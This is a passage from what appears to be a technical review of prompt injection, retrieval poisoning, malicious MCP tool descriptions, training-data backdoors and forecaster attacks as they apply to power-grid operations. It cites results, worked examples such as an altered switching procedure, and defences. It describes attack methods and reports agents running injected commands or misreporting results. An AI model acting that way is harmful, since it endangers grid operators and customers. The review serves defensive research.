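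Summaries were more vulnerable than labels partly because a model writing a summary has to decide which facts matter and how serious to make them sound, which gives it more ways to go wrong. With no defence, the forged ending never produced an explicit "benign" label in a summary, but 96% of the summaries left out the attack, downplayed it or implied that nobody needed to act. Software that searched summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these.

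Each defence had a different gap. Structured prompting helped against false authority in labels but did little against the forged ending, which imitates the boundary the tags are meant to mark. A keyword filter can remove only the phrases its developer thought of. Constrained output limits the model to a list of answers, but what it has read can still lead it to pick the wrong one. For labels under false authority, constrained output did worse than structured prompting alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restricted choice made the model more likely to answer "benign" in doubtful cases.

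Two of the four injections rarely or never worked. For the other two, the average attack success rate falls from about 50% with no defence to 23% with sanitising and 24% with constrained output. Constrained output has the lowest average over all 48 conditions, at 12% compared with 27% for no defence, but half of those conditions used the two injections that rarely or never worked.

These numbers come from tests of one small model on artificial logs. Markers and explicit rules worked much better in Yao and colleagues' tests on news articles, but those tests used different models, tasks and injections, so a utility would have to measure its own system.

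The choice of model matters. Shah tested eight models in April 2026 as agents that could run commands to repair cloud systems. Llama 3.3 70B ran the injected command word for word in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 160. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so some of its failures had little to do with the attack. It seems to have treated any repair described in a log as an instruction.

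Telling the agents to investigate without fixing anything reduced the rate to 30% for Llama and below 2% for the others. But models sometimes did damage even after spotting an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 72% of trials, yet ran some other dangerous command in 19%.

### Which grid data can carry an instruction

All of these experiments were on IT systems, and none involved SCADA or an EMS. How far they apply to a grid depends on what kind of data the model receives and who can write it.

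An attacker may be able to change a voltage reading from 228 kilovolts to 245, but the field has no room for a sentence. A breaker's status has even less room, since it is normally just open or closed. A false voltage reading could still mislead a model, but that is a separate attack from planting instructions.

With fixed alarm codes, the device sends a code, and software in the control centre looks up the wording in its own list. An attacker who can forge the code can choose which existing message appears but can't write a new one. The simulated nuclear plant in *NRT-Bench* (2026) has a fixed catalogue of alarms of this type.

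Developers can also keep free text out of the model's input. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong and Youssef, 2026) uses a language model to look for attacks in Modbus messages. Modbus is a common industrial protocol. The software sorts the values in each message into categories and gives the model a short string of tokens for those categories. A sender can influence which tokens appear but can't add any words. Kong and Youssef studied whether the model detects attacks and explains its alerts, not whether it resists injection.

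Equipment names are easier to overlook. Software usually labels the readings it gives a model, for example with the name of the line or transformer, and that label is text. Inside a utility, an attacker would normally need access to an engineering database to change it. But a homeowner can often name a battery in the manufacturer's app. If the utility receives that name along with the readings, the homeowner can put text into the model's input.

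| Data | Can it carry an instruction? | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage, power flow, breaker status | No, though it can be false | The sensor or its data link |
| Alarm code from a fixed list | Only if someone changes the wording in the list | The list |
| Asset name or description | Yes | The equipment database or a device owner's account |
| Operator note or work order | Yes | An account or outside system that can submit one |
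| Login record or error message from a networked device | Yes, if it includes the sender's text | Often only a connection to the device |

The last row is closest to the published experiments. Utilities run customer websites, remote-access gateways and firewalls, and an assistant that reads the logs from these systems faces much the same problem as the one in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. SCADA equipment should not be reachable from the public internet, so an outsider would find it harder to fill its logs with faulty requests.

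Limiting a language model's input to numbers and codes would remove most of the risk of injection, but also much of the reason for using the model. According to *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), most grid applications of these models rely on operator logs, alarm messages and documents.

AIOpsShield's method would suit only some of this text. An agent can usually diagnose a login problem without knowing the attempted username. But if an operator writes that a breaker sticks in cold weather, replacing the sentence with "Note#12" removes the information the model was supposed to use. For notes and work orders, the remaining defense is to limit what the text can make the model do.

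The closest experiment is on computer networks. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) placed instructions in tickets, alerts, logs and runbooks (written procedures for operators). Three small open models each faced 80 attacks. With no defence, they chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of cases. Marking the text as untrusted reduced this to an average of 18%, ranging from 1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 49% for Qwen2.5 7B. Asking a model to check the proposed action without showing it the text reduced the rate to 10%. False claims of approval or emergency worked better than crude instructions, which is a concern for work orders because they often mention approvals or emergencies.

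Banning configuration changes altogether still let 5% of the attacks succeed and blocked all 30 legitimate changes. The best method checked each proposed change against separate approval records, including the device, the exact change and the maintenance window. It allowed all 30 legitimate changes and none of the 240 attacks. This result is largely due to the test's design, because none of the attacks had a valid approval and the attacker couldn't alter the records. But a utility could apply the same principle. For example, it should disregard a sentence in a work order saying that the shift manager has approved an outage unless the outage system contains the approval. Even an approved action may overload the network, so its physical effects need a separate check.

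### A test on a model of the Greek grid

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an injection of this kind on a grid assistant that answers operators' questions using a software model of the Greek transmission network and historical measurements. In one of the 118 test tasks, they hid an instruction in the descriptions of network elements, which the language model reads when it looks up the grid's layout.

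They ran this task five times on their main model and three times on each of four models in a second study, for 17 runs in all. The injected text reached the model, but no unapproved action followed. Software outside the model allowed it to request only nine tools. Three of these, a simulated line outage and two forecasting jobs, also needed an operator's approval through a separate prompt. None of the tools could operate real equipment.

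When Mylonas and colleagues removed this control layer, the main model carried out all 45 requests that should have needed approval. Most were ordinary operator requests, so the comparison shows that the layer enforces approval, but not that the hidden instruction would have caused an action without it.

The layer also protects the numbers in an answer. The model receives computed summaries, such as the highest loading and the number of limit violations, and can cite a value only by its reference number, which the software then replaces with the value. When the researchers turned off both the summaries and the check on the finished answer, 9 of 132 answers contained numbers that the data did not support.

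The model still writes the words around those numbers. An instruction hidden in a description might lead it to report a line's loading correctly but describe the overload as routine. Mylonas and colleagues counted actions and checked facts but did not measure whether the hidden text changed the tone or emphasis of an answer. The 96% failure rate for undefended security summaries is a good reason to test this, but no one seems to have done so for summaries of grid alarms.

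## Manuals, specifications and tool descriptions

Mylonas and colleagues hid their instruction in equipment descriptions. Engineers often copy such text from manufacturers' data sheets, and a language model could do the copying instead. Models can also answer operators' questions from manuals and switching procedures. Staff tend to trust these documents more than a stranger's email, and a false statement in one may stay in use for years.

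### False values in data sheets

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (November 2026) tested injected text in industrial documents that models turn into compliance records. They gave five models six tasks: converting a product data sheet into a standard digital record, summarising chemical hazards, writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, extracting terms from suppliers' quotes, writing inspection reports and classifying goods for customs. Each model wrote one synthetic document for each task, which the researchers then edited for realism.

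The researchers put the injected text at a random place in the document or at the end of the prompt. A program searched each output for signs that the model had obeyed. Across 3,000 trials, 65% of the injections succeeded. The rate was 73% at the end of the prompt and 57% inside the document. The 57% figure matters more to a utility, because a supplier can add text to a data sheet but normally can't edit the utility's prompt.

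The table shows success rates in per cent, with both positions combined. The second column gives the lowest and highest rates among the six tasks, averaged over all five models.

| What the injected text told the model to do | Range over tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| State false information | 74–97 | 100 | 45 |
| Leave information out | 27–78 | about 63 | 5 |
| Change the output format | 61–71 | 46 | 1 |
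| Disclose information | 61–71 | 40 | 2 |
| Disregard part of its task | 36–58 | 30 | 0 |

Three small open models, from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, did much worse, with overall rates of 84 to 90%. The Claude model's overall rate was 11%, though the paper gives its version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. Falsification was the most effective technique in every task and reached 97% for maintenance work orders. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a value looks more like a normal part of the job than a request to ignore the rules.

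As in Shah's tests, spotting an attack didn't always prevent the damage. In one procurement task, the Claude model noticed an instruction to change the price, kept the real total and reported the attempt. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number seemed out of place, but included the number in the warning.

A false value in a data sheet could affect grid operation even if the control room uses no language model. In the earlier substation example, contingency analysis warned that a line rated for 90 MW might have to carry 101 MW. If a model had copied a falsified rating of 110 MW from the data sheet into the equipment database, the warning would not have appeared.

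Watson and colleagues did not test any defences. Their output format forbade extra fields, which they think made the format harder to change, but they did not compare results with and without this rule. They recommend checking values against several sources and having people review the output.

### How a planted passage changes an answer

A model that converts a data sheet reads the whole document, whereas a model using RAG reads only the passages that a search returns. The software first cuts the documents into passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then turns the question into an embedding and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it, often the top five. Some systems search by keyword instead, or combine the two methods.

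An attacker who plants a passage therefore has to meet two conditions, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The search must return the passage, and the passage must then make the model give the false answer. If the model would not otherwise give that answer,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

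Suppose a substation called Ashby has two transformers, T1 and T2. Each supplies half the customers, and a normally open breaker, the bus tie, can connect the two halves. The document store contains two versions of the procedure for taking T2 out of service.

| Step | Revision 4 (genuine) | Revision 5 (altered) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that T1 can carry the whole load | Check that T1 can carry the whole load |
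| 2 | Close the bus tie | Open T2's breakers |
| 3 | Open T2's breakers | Close the bus tie |

In the altered version, T2's customers lose power between steps 2 and 3. When an operator asks for the switching order, the search will probably return both versions, because the attacker copied almost all of the real procedure's wording. A model that selects the latest revision, normally a sensible rule, will then use the wrong one. A filter for suspicious instructions would find nothing, since every line is a normal switching step. An experienced operator might well notice this change, but would be less likely to notice a slightly altered load limit.

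Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed how much the second condition matters. They planted one passage for each of 100 general-knowledge questions and tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

| Planted passage | Retrieved (%) | False answer, range over models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised only to be retrieved | 100 | 2–6 |
| Also supports the false answer | 99 | 52–69 |
| Also presents the true answer as outdated | 98 | 89–97 |

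The most effective passage works much like the false revision number at Ashby. Warning the model not to follow instructions in the documents did not change the passage's effect, presumably because the passage contains a false claim and no instruction. Unlike poisoned training data, a planted passage does not change the model, so deleting the passage ends the attack.

### Planted passages, genuine passages and search methods

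One planted document can be enough to contaminate search results. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested only the search step, on 623 questions about science and medicine. When they planted one document containing the question, a combined keyword and embedding search returned it in the top ten results for all the science questions and 89% of the medical ones. Planting five documents raised the medical figure only to 91%. The extra documents mainly pushed genuine ones out of the results: the share of science questions with at least one relevant genuine document in the top ten fell from 66% without an attack to 65% with one planted document and 55% with five.

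The attacker doesn't need to know the exact question. On longer science questions, documents containing two randomly chosen significant words from the question reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, and those containing four reached it 89.5% of the time. Questions to a utility's assistant would often be easier to predict, because they name a piece of equipment and a standard task.

The attack is much harder when genuine passages compete with the planted ones. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) planted several passages per question and then added genuine passages that supported the right answer. The table shows the success rates of two of the attacks, in per cent.

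| Genuine passages added per question | Passages supporting the false answer | Passages also undermining the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 88 |
| 5 | 11 | 50 |
| 30 | 3 | 20 |

The results probably overstate the protection a utility would get. The researchers began each added passage with the exact question, which helped the passage rank highly. A utility also wouldn't normally keep 30 separately written procedures for the same switching job. Its store is more like the first row, with one or a few correct documents.

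Changing the search method helps less reliably. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded in 90 to 97% of cases with three embedding models. Sung and colleagues compared keyword search, two kinds of embedding search and a combination. With five planted documents per question, every method returned at least one of them for all the science questions and for 82 to 99% of the medical ones.

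Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, found at first that adding keyword search blocked his attack. The attack needed the search to return two planted documents together, which happened in 38% of 50 trials with embedding search alone and in none with keyword search added. But he had optimised those documents only for embedding search. When he optimised them for both methods, the search returned both documents in all 25 trials. That test used a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full 67,941, so the planted documents had less competition. His first result differs from Sung and colleagues' because their planted documents repeated the question's words and so matched on keywords too.

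Filtering the results can also remove genuine documents. Sung and colleagues rejected documents that contained at least 95% of the question's significant words, giving more weight to rare ones. This blocked every planted document that copied the whole question, but it also halved search quality on the medical questions when there was no attack. At Ashby, such a filter might reject the real procedure because its title matches the question.

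Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested seven defences. The best was TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other changes to the system. With TrustRAG, attacks aimed at producing a specific false answer succeeded 3 to 6% of the time on the original question set. However, the system then answered only 68 to 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% before any attack. A filter for unnatural wording had almost no effect.

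The result also depends on the model. Thornton gave five models planted documents with harmful security advice, such as how to bypass a login system. GPT-5.3 produced the advice in 7 of 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. Safety training may help less with grid documents than with these, because a model may refuse to explain how to bypass a login when the request itself looks harmful, but it has no such reason to refuse to give a switching order.

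No published study seems to have tested retrieval poisoning on a utility's own document store. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) comes fairly close. It describes an attack on a store of 60 mission rules, where the planted rules ranked highly for every type of operator question. Thornton also tested poisoning on a collection of 156,777 technical documents from a network security company. Three planted documents written for other collections never appeared in the results, while three tailored to this one ranked first or second. Three trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an attacker would benefit from knowing which embedding model a utility uses.

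### Tool descriptions in MCP

A model can also take instructions from a tool's description. When an application connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. The client, which is the part of the application that manages this connection, passes the list to the model. The model needs the descriptions to decide which tool to use, but whoever runs the server can also put instructions in them.

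A model may read a tool's malicious description even if it never calls the tool. Suppose an agent for grid studies uses a trusted simulator and an outside weather tool. An attacker could write in the weather tool's description that the simulator's line ratings already include a safety margin, so the agent should ignore small overloads. The simulator would still calculate correctly, but the agent would misreport its results.

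*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., March 2026) reports tests of seven MCP clients from November 2025. The researchers set up a server with malicious tool descriptions and tried four attacks on each client: reading private files, recording the use of other tools, showing the user a deceptive link, and downloading and running a script.

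| Client | Attack succeeded | Partly succeeded | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cline | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Langflow | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Desktop | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Continue | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The success rate therefore ranged from 0% to 100%. The five clients with a rate of 0% had no complete failures, but each had at least one partial failure. With four attacks per client, a single result changes the rate by 25 percentage points. The tested versions are also more than a year old.

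In the safer clients, much of the protection came from the model, which refused to read the private files or download the script. Cline also detected suspicious patterns, warned the user and showed the tool's inputs clearly. Cursor gave no warnings and made the inputs hard to see. Two clients avoided the deceptive link only because they run in a text terminal. None of the seven clients thoroughly checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

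Huang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the clients, but the clients did not all use the same model. Four used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of them alongside a second model. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, and Cursor chose among several models. The test therefore can't fully separate the effect of the client from that of the model.

Relying on the model to refuse to follow poisoned tool descriptions would be risky. Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark that tested 20 agents with such descriptions. The attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time, and the agent that refused most often did so in fewer than 3% of cases. A false statement about line ratings would probably be harder for a model to recognise as an attack than an instruction to read private files.

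### Controls on documents and tools

Most research on defences starts after the false document is in the store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 studies of attacks on RAG and 56 of defences. In 42 of the attack studies, the attacker began by planting material in the store, but only four of the defence studies focused on protecting the store or tracing bad answers back to it. Utilities can still apply ordinary document controls to the store, though none protects it completely.

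A digital signature lets software check who issued a document and whether anyone has changed it since. If the store accepted only procedures signed by the utility's operations department, it would reject the altered revision at Ashby. Signatures could also expose forged vendor notices sent directly to operators. But a supplier can sign a data sheet that contains a false rating or an injected instruction, and an outdated procedure still has a valid signature. In RAG, the signature covers the whole file but the model receives only a passage from it, so the software has to check the file when importing it and record which file each passage came from.

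Version control deals with outdated procedures. The search should cover only the current approved version, and the software should take the revision's status from the document system, not from a number printed in the text. If someone finds a false passage, the version history shows who added it and when, but not which answers it affected. Version control doesn't help if a reviewer approves a bad change, or if the assistant also searches old copies in email and shared folders. Limiting the search to one version also removes the competing genuine passages that made the attacks in the benchmark less effective, so if an attacker alters that version, nothing else in the store will contradict it.

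Access rights limit who can add or change documents. These write restrictions matter most against poisoning, since limits on reading mainly protect confidential information. Access controls fail if an attacker steals an authorised account, and they can't exclude outsiders whose documents the utility needs, such as equipment suppliers. One partial remedy is to keep suppliers' documents in a separate store and let the assistant answer switching questions only from the utility's own procedures.

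A utility that uses MCP can keep a list of approved tools and block all others, but a server can change a tool's description after approval. Huang and colleagues recommend signing tool definitions and requiring a new registration for any change, though they did not test these measures. Even an unchanged, approved tool can return poisoned text. For example, a document search tool would pass the altered Ashby procedure to the model while working exactly as described.

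## Corrupted data behind forecasts and fine-tuned models

A utility can delete a planted document, but it has to retrain or replace a model trained on false data, because training builds the data's influence into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Attackers can also falsify the readings a model uses for a forecast, without changing the model itself.

| Stage | Who chooses the data | What the attacker must control |
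|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's developer | Web pages or other public text that the developer collects |
| Fine-tuning | The utility, or whoever adapts the model | Some of the records or labels, or the adapted model itself |
| Forecasting | The utility and its data suppliers | Some of the recent readings |

### Poisoned text in pretraining

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights, that is about 155,000 documents of typical length, which seemed impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that far fewer can be enough (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, October 2025).

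Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

An attack with 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, but 100 documents were too few. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

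Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and an operator would notice it at once. A wrong but plausible switching order for one substation would be more dangerous, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant one. Souly and colleagues also didn't give these models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, they planted a behaviour that made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

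Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a harder behaviour and included the later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three small models to make them issue one particular harmful command, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if it issued the harmful command at least once.

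When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.1% with the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A rare string planted in material the agent read triggered the attack on only 10.5% of requests, even with the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

These runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents. A single training run with 2,500 and the rare string had a success rate of 1.4%. This suggests that harder behaviours need many more than 250 documents, although the two studies differ in other ways too. The command was also always the same, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, as bad dispatch advice would have to.

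Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size, but milder effects may fade more in larger models after instruction training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planted public comments that made models favour one named entity over another. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text raised how often the smallest model preferred that entity from 55% to 74%. After instruction training, this model kept about 40% of the shift, while models 10 to 20 times larger kept less than 15%.

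A utility can't inspect a developer's pretraining data. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, which works whatever the trigger is.

### Fine-tuning on a utility's records

A utility has more control over fine-tuning because it can choose and inspect the examples, but a large archive may not offset a few false ones. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

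An attacker may not need access to the utility's records. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, November 2025) describes a hypothetical security team at a critical infrastructure operator that uses a language model to sort alerts. The team finds a fine-tuned version of the same model with a better benchmark score and switches to it, unaware that someone has trained it to dismiss every alert about one user, Alice.

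To test this, Karlsen and Eilertsen created 1,000 correctly labelled synthetic alerts, 85% of them harmless. They added 100 alerts about malicious activity by Alice, mislabelled as harmless, and held back 100 more for testing. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama: Alice's attacks dismissed | Qwen3 4B: accuracy | Qwen: Alice's attacks dismissed |
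|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 0 | 17.3 | 0 |
| Clean alerts | 96 | 20 | 86 | 71 |
| Poisoned alerts | 82.7 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 |

The poisoned models may have learned to call every alert harmless, which is a simpler explanation than the perfect backdoor Karlsen and Eilertsen describe. Such a model would dismiss all of Alice's attacks and still be right about 85% of the time. The two poisoned models have identical scores, and their 82.7% and untrained Qwen's 17.3% add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if untrained Qwen called every alert malicious and both poisoned models called every alert harmless. The training would then have ruined the classifiers for all users. The paper does not give results for other users' malicious alerts, which would settle the question.

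Accuracy was as misleading here as it was for the incident messages, because it rose from 18% to 83% in a model that missed attacks. The team should have separately checked what share of attacks the model caught for different users and systems.

The experiments show that a modest number of false examples can change the behaviour of models that a utility might adapt. But none of these models was trained on a utility's records. The experiments therefore don't show how many false outage requests or maintenance notes would corrupt a tool like California's Genie, which is trained on such records, or whether a utility's acceptance tests would catch the change.

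### Backdoors in forecasts that drive grid decisions

Backdoor research on numerical forecasters has come closer to grid operation. Chen, Xie and colleagues studied forecasts of distributed energy resources, such as solar panels, in *Mind the Intention* (June 2026). Their main forecaster, PatchTST, uses the same general architecture as a language model, but it learns only from numerical series and can't read or write text. They explicitly exclude forecasters based on language models.

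The attacker plants a trigger in the training data, followed by false future values. Later, the attacker inserts the trigger into live readings, and the model produces the false forecast. Chen and colleagues chose physically plausible false values that would make the resulting schedule as costly as possible.

They simulated four standard distribution networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 nodes. The model forecast the next 24 hours in 15-minute steps, an optimiser used the forecast to plan the day, and the researchers applied the plan to the actual conditions. They compared the result with the best possible plan under perfect foresight. The table shows averages across the four networks, all in per cent. The violations are mainly voltages more than 5% from their nominal value.

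| Task and objective | Excess over best plan: clean model | Excess: backdoored model | Violations: clean model | Violations: backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control: minimise power losses and voltage violations | 11.0 | 87.3 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Dispatch: minimise operating cost | 1.3 | 18.5 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Both, plus electric vehicle charging | 3.1 | 27.8 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

In one example on the 33-node network, the false forecast overestimated solar output, so the batteries stored too little energy. In the evening, the operator had to buy power at peak prices and cut back vehicle charging. The voltage-control settings did not change. In a variant where the operator could not reduce charging, the optimiser found no workable plan. The main result was higher cost, and the study does not show a blackout.

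The backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the live readings. Someone with access to the readings could falsify them directly, but a backdoor lets the attacker choose the false forecast in advance and trigger it with a small change. Access to the training data may be easier to get. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) considers organisations that train private forecasters on public or outside data that an attacker has poisoned.

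Chen and colleagues tested two anomaly detectors, and neither did better than chance at finding the poisoned data. Checks for physically impossible values also found almost nothing, although they could catch older attacks whose data showed solar power at night. The backdoored model was nearly as accurate as a clean one on normal data, with an average error of 0.172 against 0.163 on the 33-node network. The researchers did not test defences that work during training.

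### Checking data before and during training

In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 existing backdoor defences to forecasting and found most of them weak. The three that filter the data before training barely helped. The standard attack alters only 30% of the data channels, such as individual sensors, at 3% of the points in time, so a filter that evaluates all the channels together processes mostly clean data.

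Retraining on verified clean data helped somewhat. TimeGuard, the researchers' own method, does not need such data. It examines each channel separately and looks for stretches that resemble each other too closely, since a planted pattern has to recur for the model to learn it. It also checks how well a second model can reconstruct earlier values from later ones, because the attacker plants a link in only one direction. Training starts with the stretches that look most trustworthy and gradually adds more.

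Nguyen and colleagues measured how far a triggered forecast stayed from the attacker's target. On road traffic data, under the strongest attack in the main comparison, the distance was 14.2 with no defence, 15.2 with the best filter and 39.3 with TimeGuard. TimeGuard raised the error on clean inputs by less than 3%. On data from an electricity transformer, it increased the distance from 0.81 to 1.44 but raised the clean error by 14%. It also worked on one forecaster based on a language model. TimeGuard predates *Mind the Intention*, so it may not stop that paper's attack.

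These results give utilities reason to check each sensor's history separately and record who supplied it. Verifying part of that history against an independent source, such as billing meters or substation totals, would also be useful, because several of the better defences need data known to be clean.

### Altered readings at forecast time

Researchers use the term "time-series language model" for several kinds of model. In one method, a general model such as GPT-4 continues a sequence of readings written out as digits. Time-LLM leaves a text model unchanged and trains small additional layers to translate readings into a form the text model can process. TimeGPT and TimesFM learn from numerical series alone and contain no text model.

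In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked language-model forecasters by changing their inputs by 2% of the data's average value. The attacker could query the model but not see inside it. The table shows the percentage rise in average error on two sets of electricity transformer readings, both under the attack and under random noise of the same size.

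| Forecaster | First set: noise | First set: attack | Second set: noise | Second set: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given digits | 5 | 15 | 13 | 22 |
| Time-LLM, using GPT-2 | 14 | 23 | −2 | 22 |
| TimeGPT | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| iTransformer, a conventional forecaster | −1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust. In these tests, this held for the two that contain a text model, but TimeGPT did about as well as the conventional forecaster. The text models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

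*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later study of electricity demand, found a different order. It used hourly consumption data from northern Illinois and Romania. The attack raised Time-LLM's average error by 16% in Illinois and 33% in Romania, compared with 59% and 175% for TimeGPT. But Time-LLM was much less accurate before the attack, and TimeGPT still had the smaller error under attack. A forecaster that contains a text model is therefore not reliably easier to mislead.

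Many published attacks are also harder to carry out than they look. They calculate a new set of changes for each forecast, but successive forecasts share most of their inputs. If a model uses the last 96 hourly readings and runs every hour, each reading appears in 96 forecasts. The attack may require a different false value for that reading in each forecast, but an attacker who alters it in the utility's database can give it only one. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) raises this objection and also reports attacks that work when each reading has a single false value.

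Ma and colleagues' defence makes several forecasts, each from a subset of the input readings, such as every third one. These forecasts tend to agree when the data is genuine, but diverge when an attacker has altered the data using changes tuned to the full sequence. With Time-LLM on the Illinois data, the method missed 0.9% of altered inputs and wrongly flagged 3.5% of genuine ones. At one forecast an hour, this false alarm rate would produce about six false alarms a week.

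In *Detect, Repair and Audit* (November 2026), Shi, Sun and colleagues also try to repair the input so that forecasting can continue. The best version of their detector scored at least 0.92 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detector never scored above 0.32.

To repair a suspicious input, the software finds a similar stretch of the same customer's clean history and uses it to set how much to smooth the new readings. Under normal conditions, this removed 62% of the distortion, and 2% of the repairs made the forecast noticeably worse. During rare events, it removed only 29%, and 10% of the repairs did harm. The software also left 45% of the inputs it had flagged unrepaired because it found no good match. The repair is therefore weakest in unusual conditions such as heatwaves, when a utility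 most needs a good forecast.

### One bad hour in a good average

The tests on forecasters based on language models mostly report average error, which says little about the cost to a grid. Suppose two forecasts both underestimate demand in every hour of a day. Forecast A is 10 MW too low throughout. Forecast B is 5 MW too low for 23 hours and 120 MW too low at 7 pm. B's average error is

$$\frac{23 \times 5 + 120}{24} \approx 9.8 \text{ MW}$$

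so by this measure B is slightly better. Now suppose the utility can cover a shortfall of up to 50 MW from reserves at $20 per megawatt-hour, and must pay $1,000 per megawatt-hour for anything beyond that. Forecast A costs it $4,800 over the day. Forecast B costs $73,300, of which $70,000 is for the last 70 MW at 7 pm.

Squaring the errors before averaging them would give B a much worse score than A, 624 against 100. But the squared score would be the same if the 120 MW error came at 3 am, when the utility might have plenty of cheap spare capacity. Over a longer period, even a large error barely changes the average. A backdoor that caused one 120 MW error in a year would add less than 0.02 MW to the annual average error.

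In simulations, Chen and colleagues also found that an older backdoor, designed only to produce a chosen false forecast, moved the forecast further than theirs did but caused less operating loss. Their method first looked for the part of the day when an error would cost the most. A utility can use the same calculation defensively by running past forecasts through its scheduling software to find the hours when errors would have been expensive.

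## A simulated nuclear control room run by language models

Chen and colleagues judged their backdoor by its effect on the grid. *NRT-Bench*, a benchmark from June 2026, similarly judges attacks by their effect on a simulated nuclear power plant. A team of language models runs the plant while an attacker sends them messages, and an attack counts as successful only if the plant becomes unsafe. The benchmark does not simulate a grid control centre, but no published grid experiment seems to combine a team of operator models, a persistent attacker and a physical measure of harm.

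### The operators, the plant and the attacker

The team has five roles. A senior operator has final command, a reactor operator and a turbine operator each control one side of the plant, a field operator can take only minor actions, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. In each run, one model plays all five roles.

The plant is a text simulation with 14 measured quantities, such as coolant pressure and reactor power. At every time step, software updates them and recalculates the state of six critical safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, carrying that heat away from the plant, keeping the coolant circuit intact, keeping the containment building intact, and controlling radioactivity. Each function is intact, degraded or lost, and the run ends as soon as one is lost.

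The attacker can reach the operators through four channels: writing as an outsider with a work request, posing as a manager or maintenance worker, sending vendor advisories and draft procedures, or speaking through a compromised software agent that the operators consult. A session lasts up to ten turns. After each turn, the attacker learns whether a safeguard blocked the message and sees short excerpts of the operators' reactions, the plant's general condition and the number of active alarms. Few outsiders would get that much feedback from a real control room, but almost all the successful attacks worked within three turns.

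Fixed rules, rather than the operators' own judgment of risk, give each action a level of authority based on its type, the equipment and the condition of the plant. Bypassing a safety system is always forbidden. High-impact actions need approval from a "mock human console", a program that applies rules.

### Measuring harm by the state of the plant

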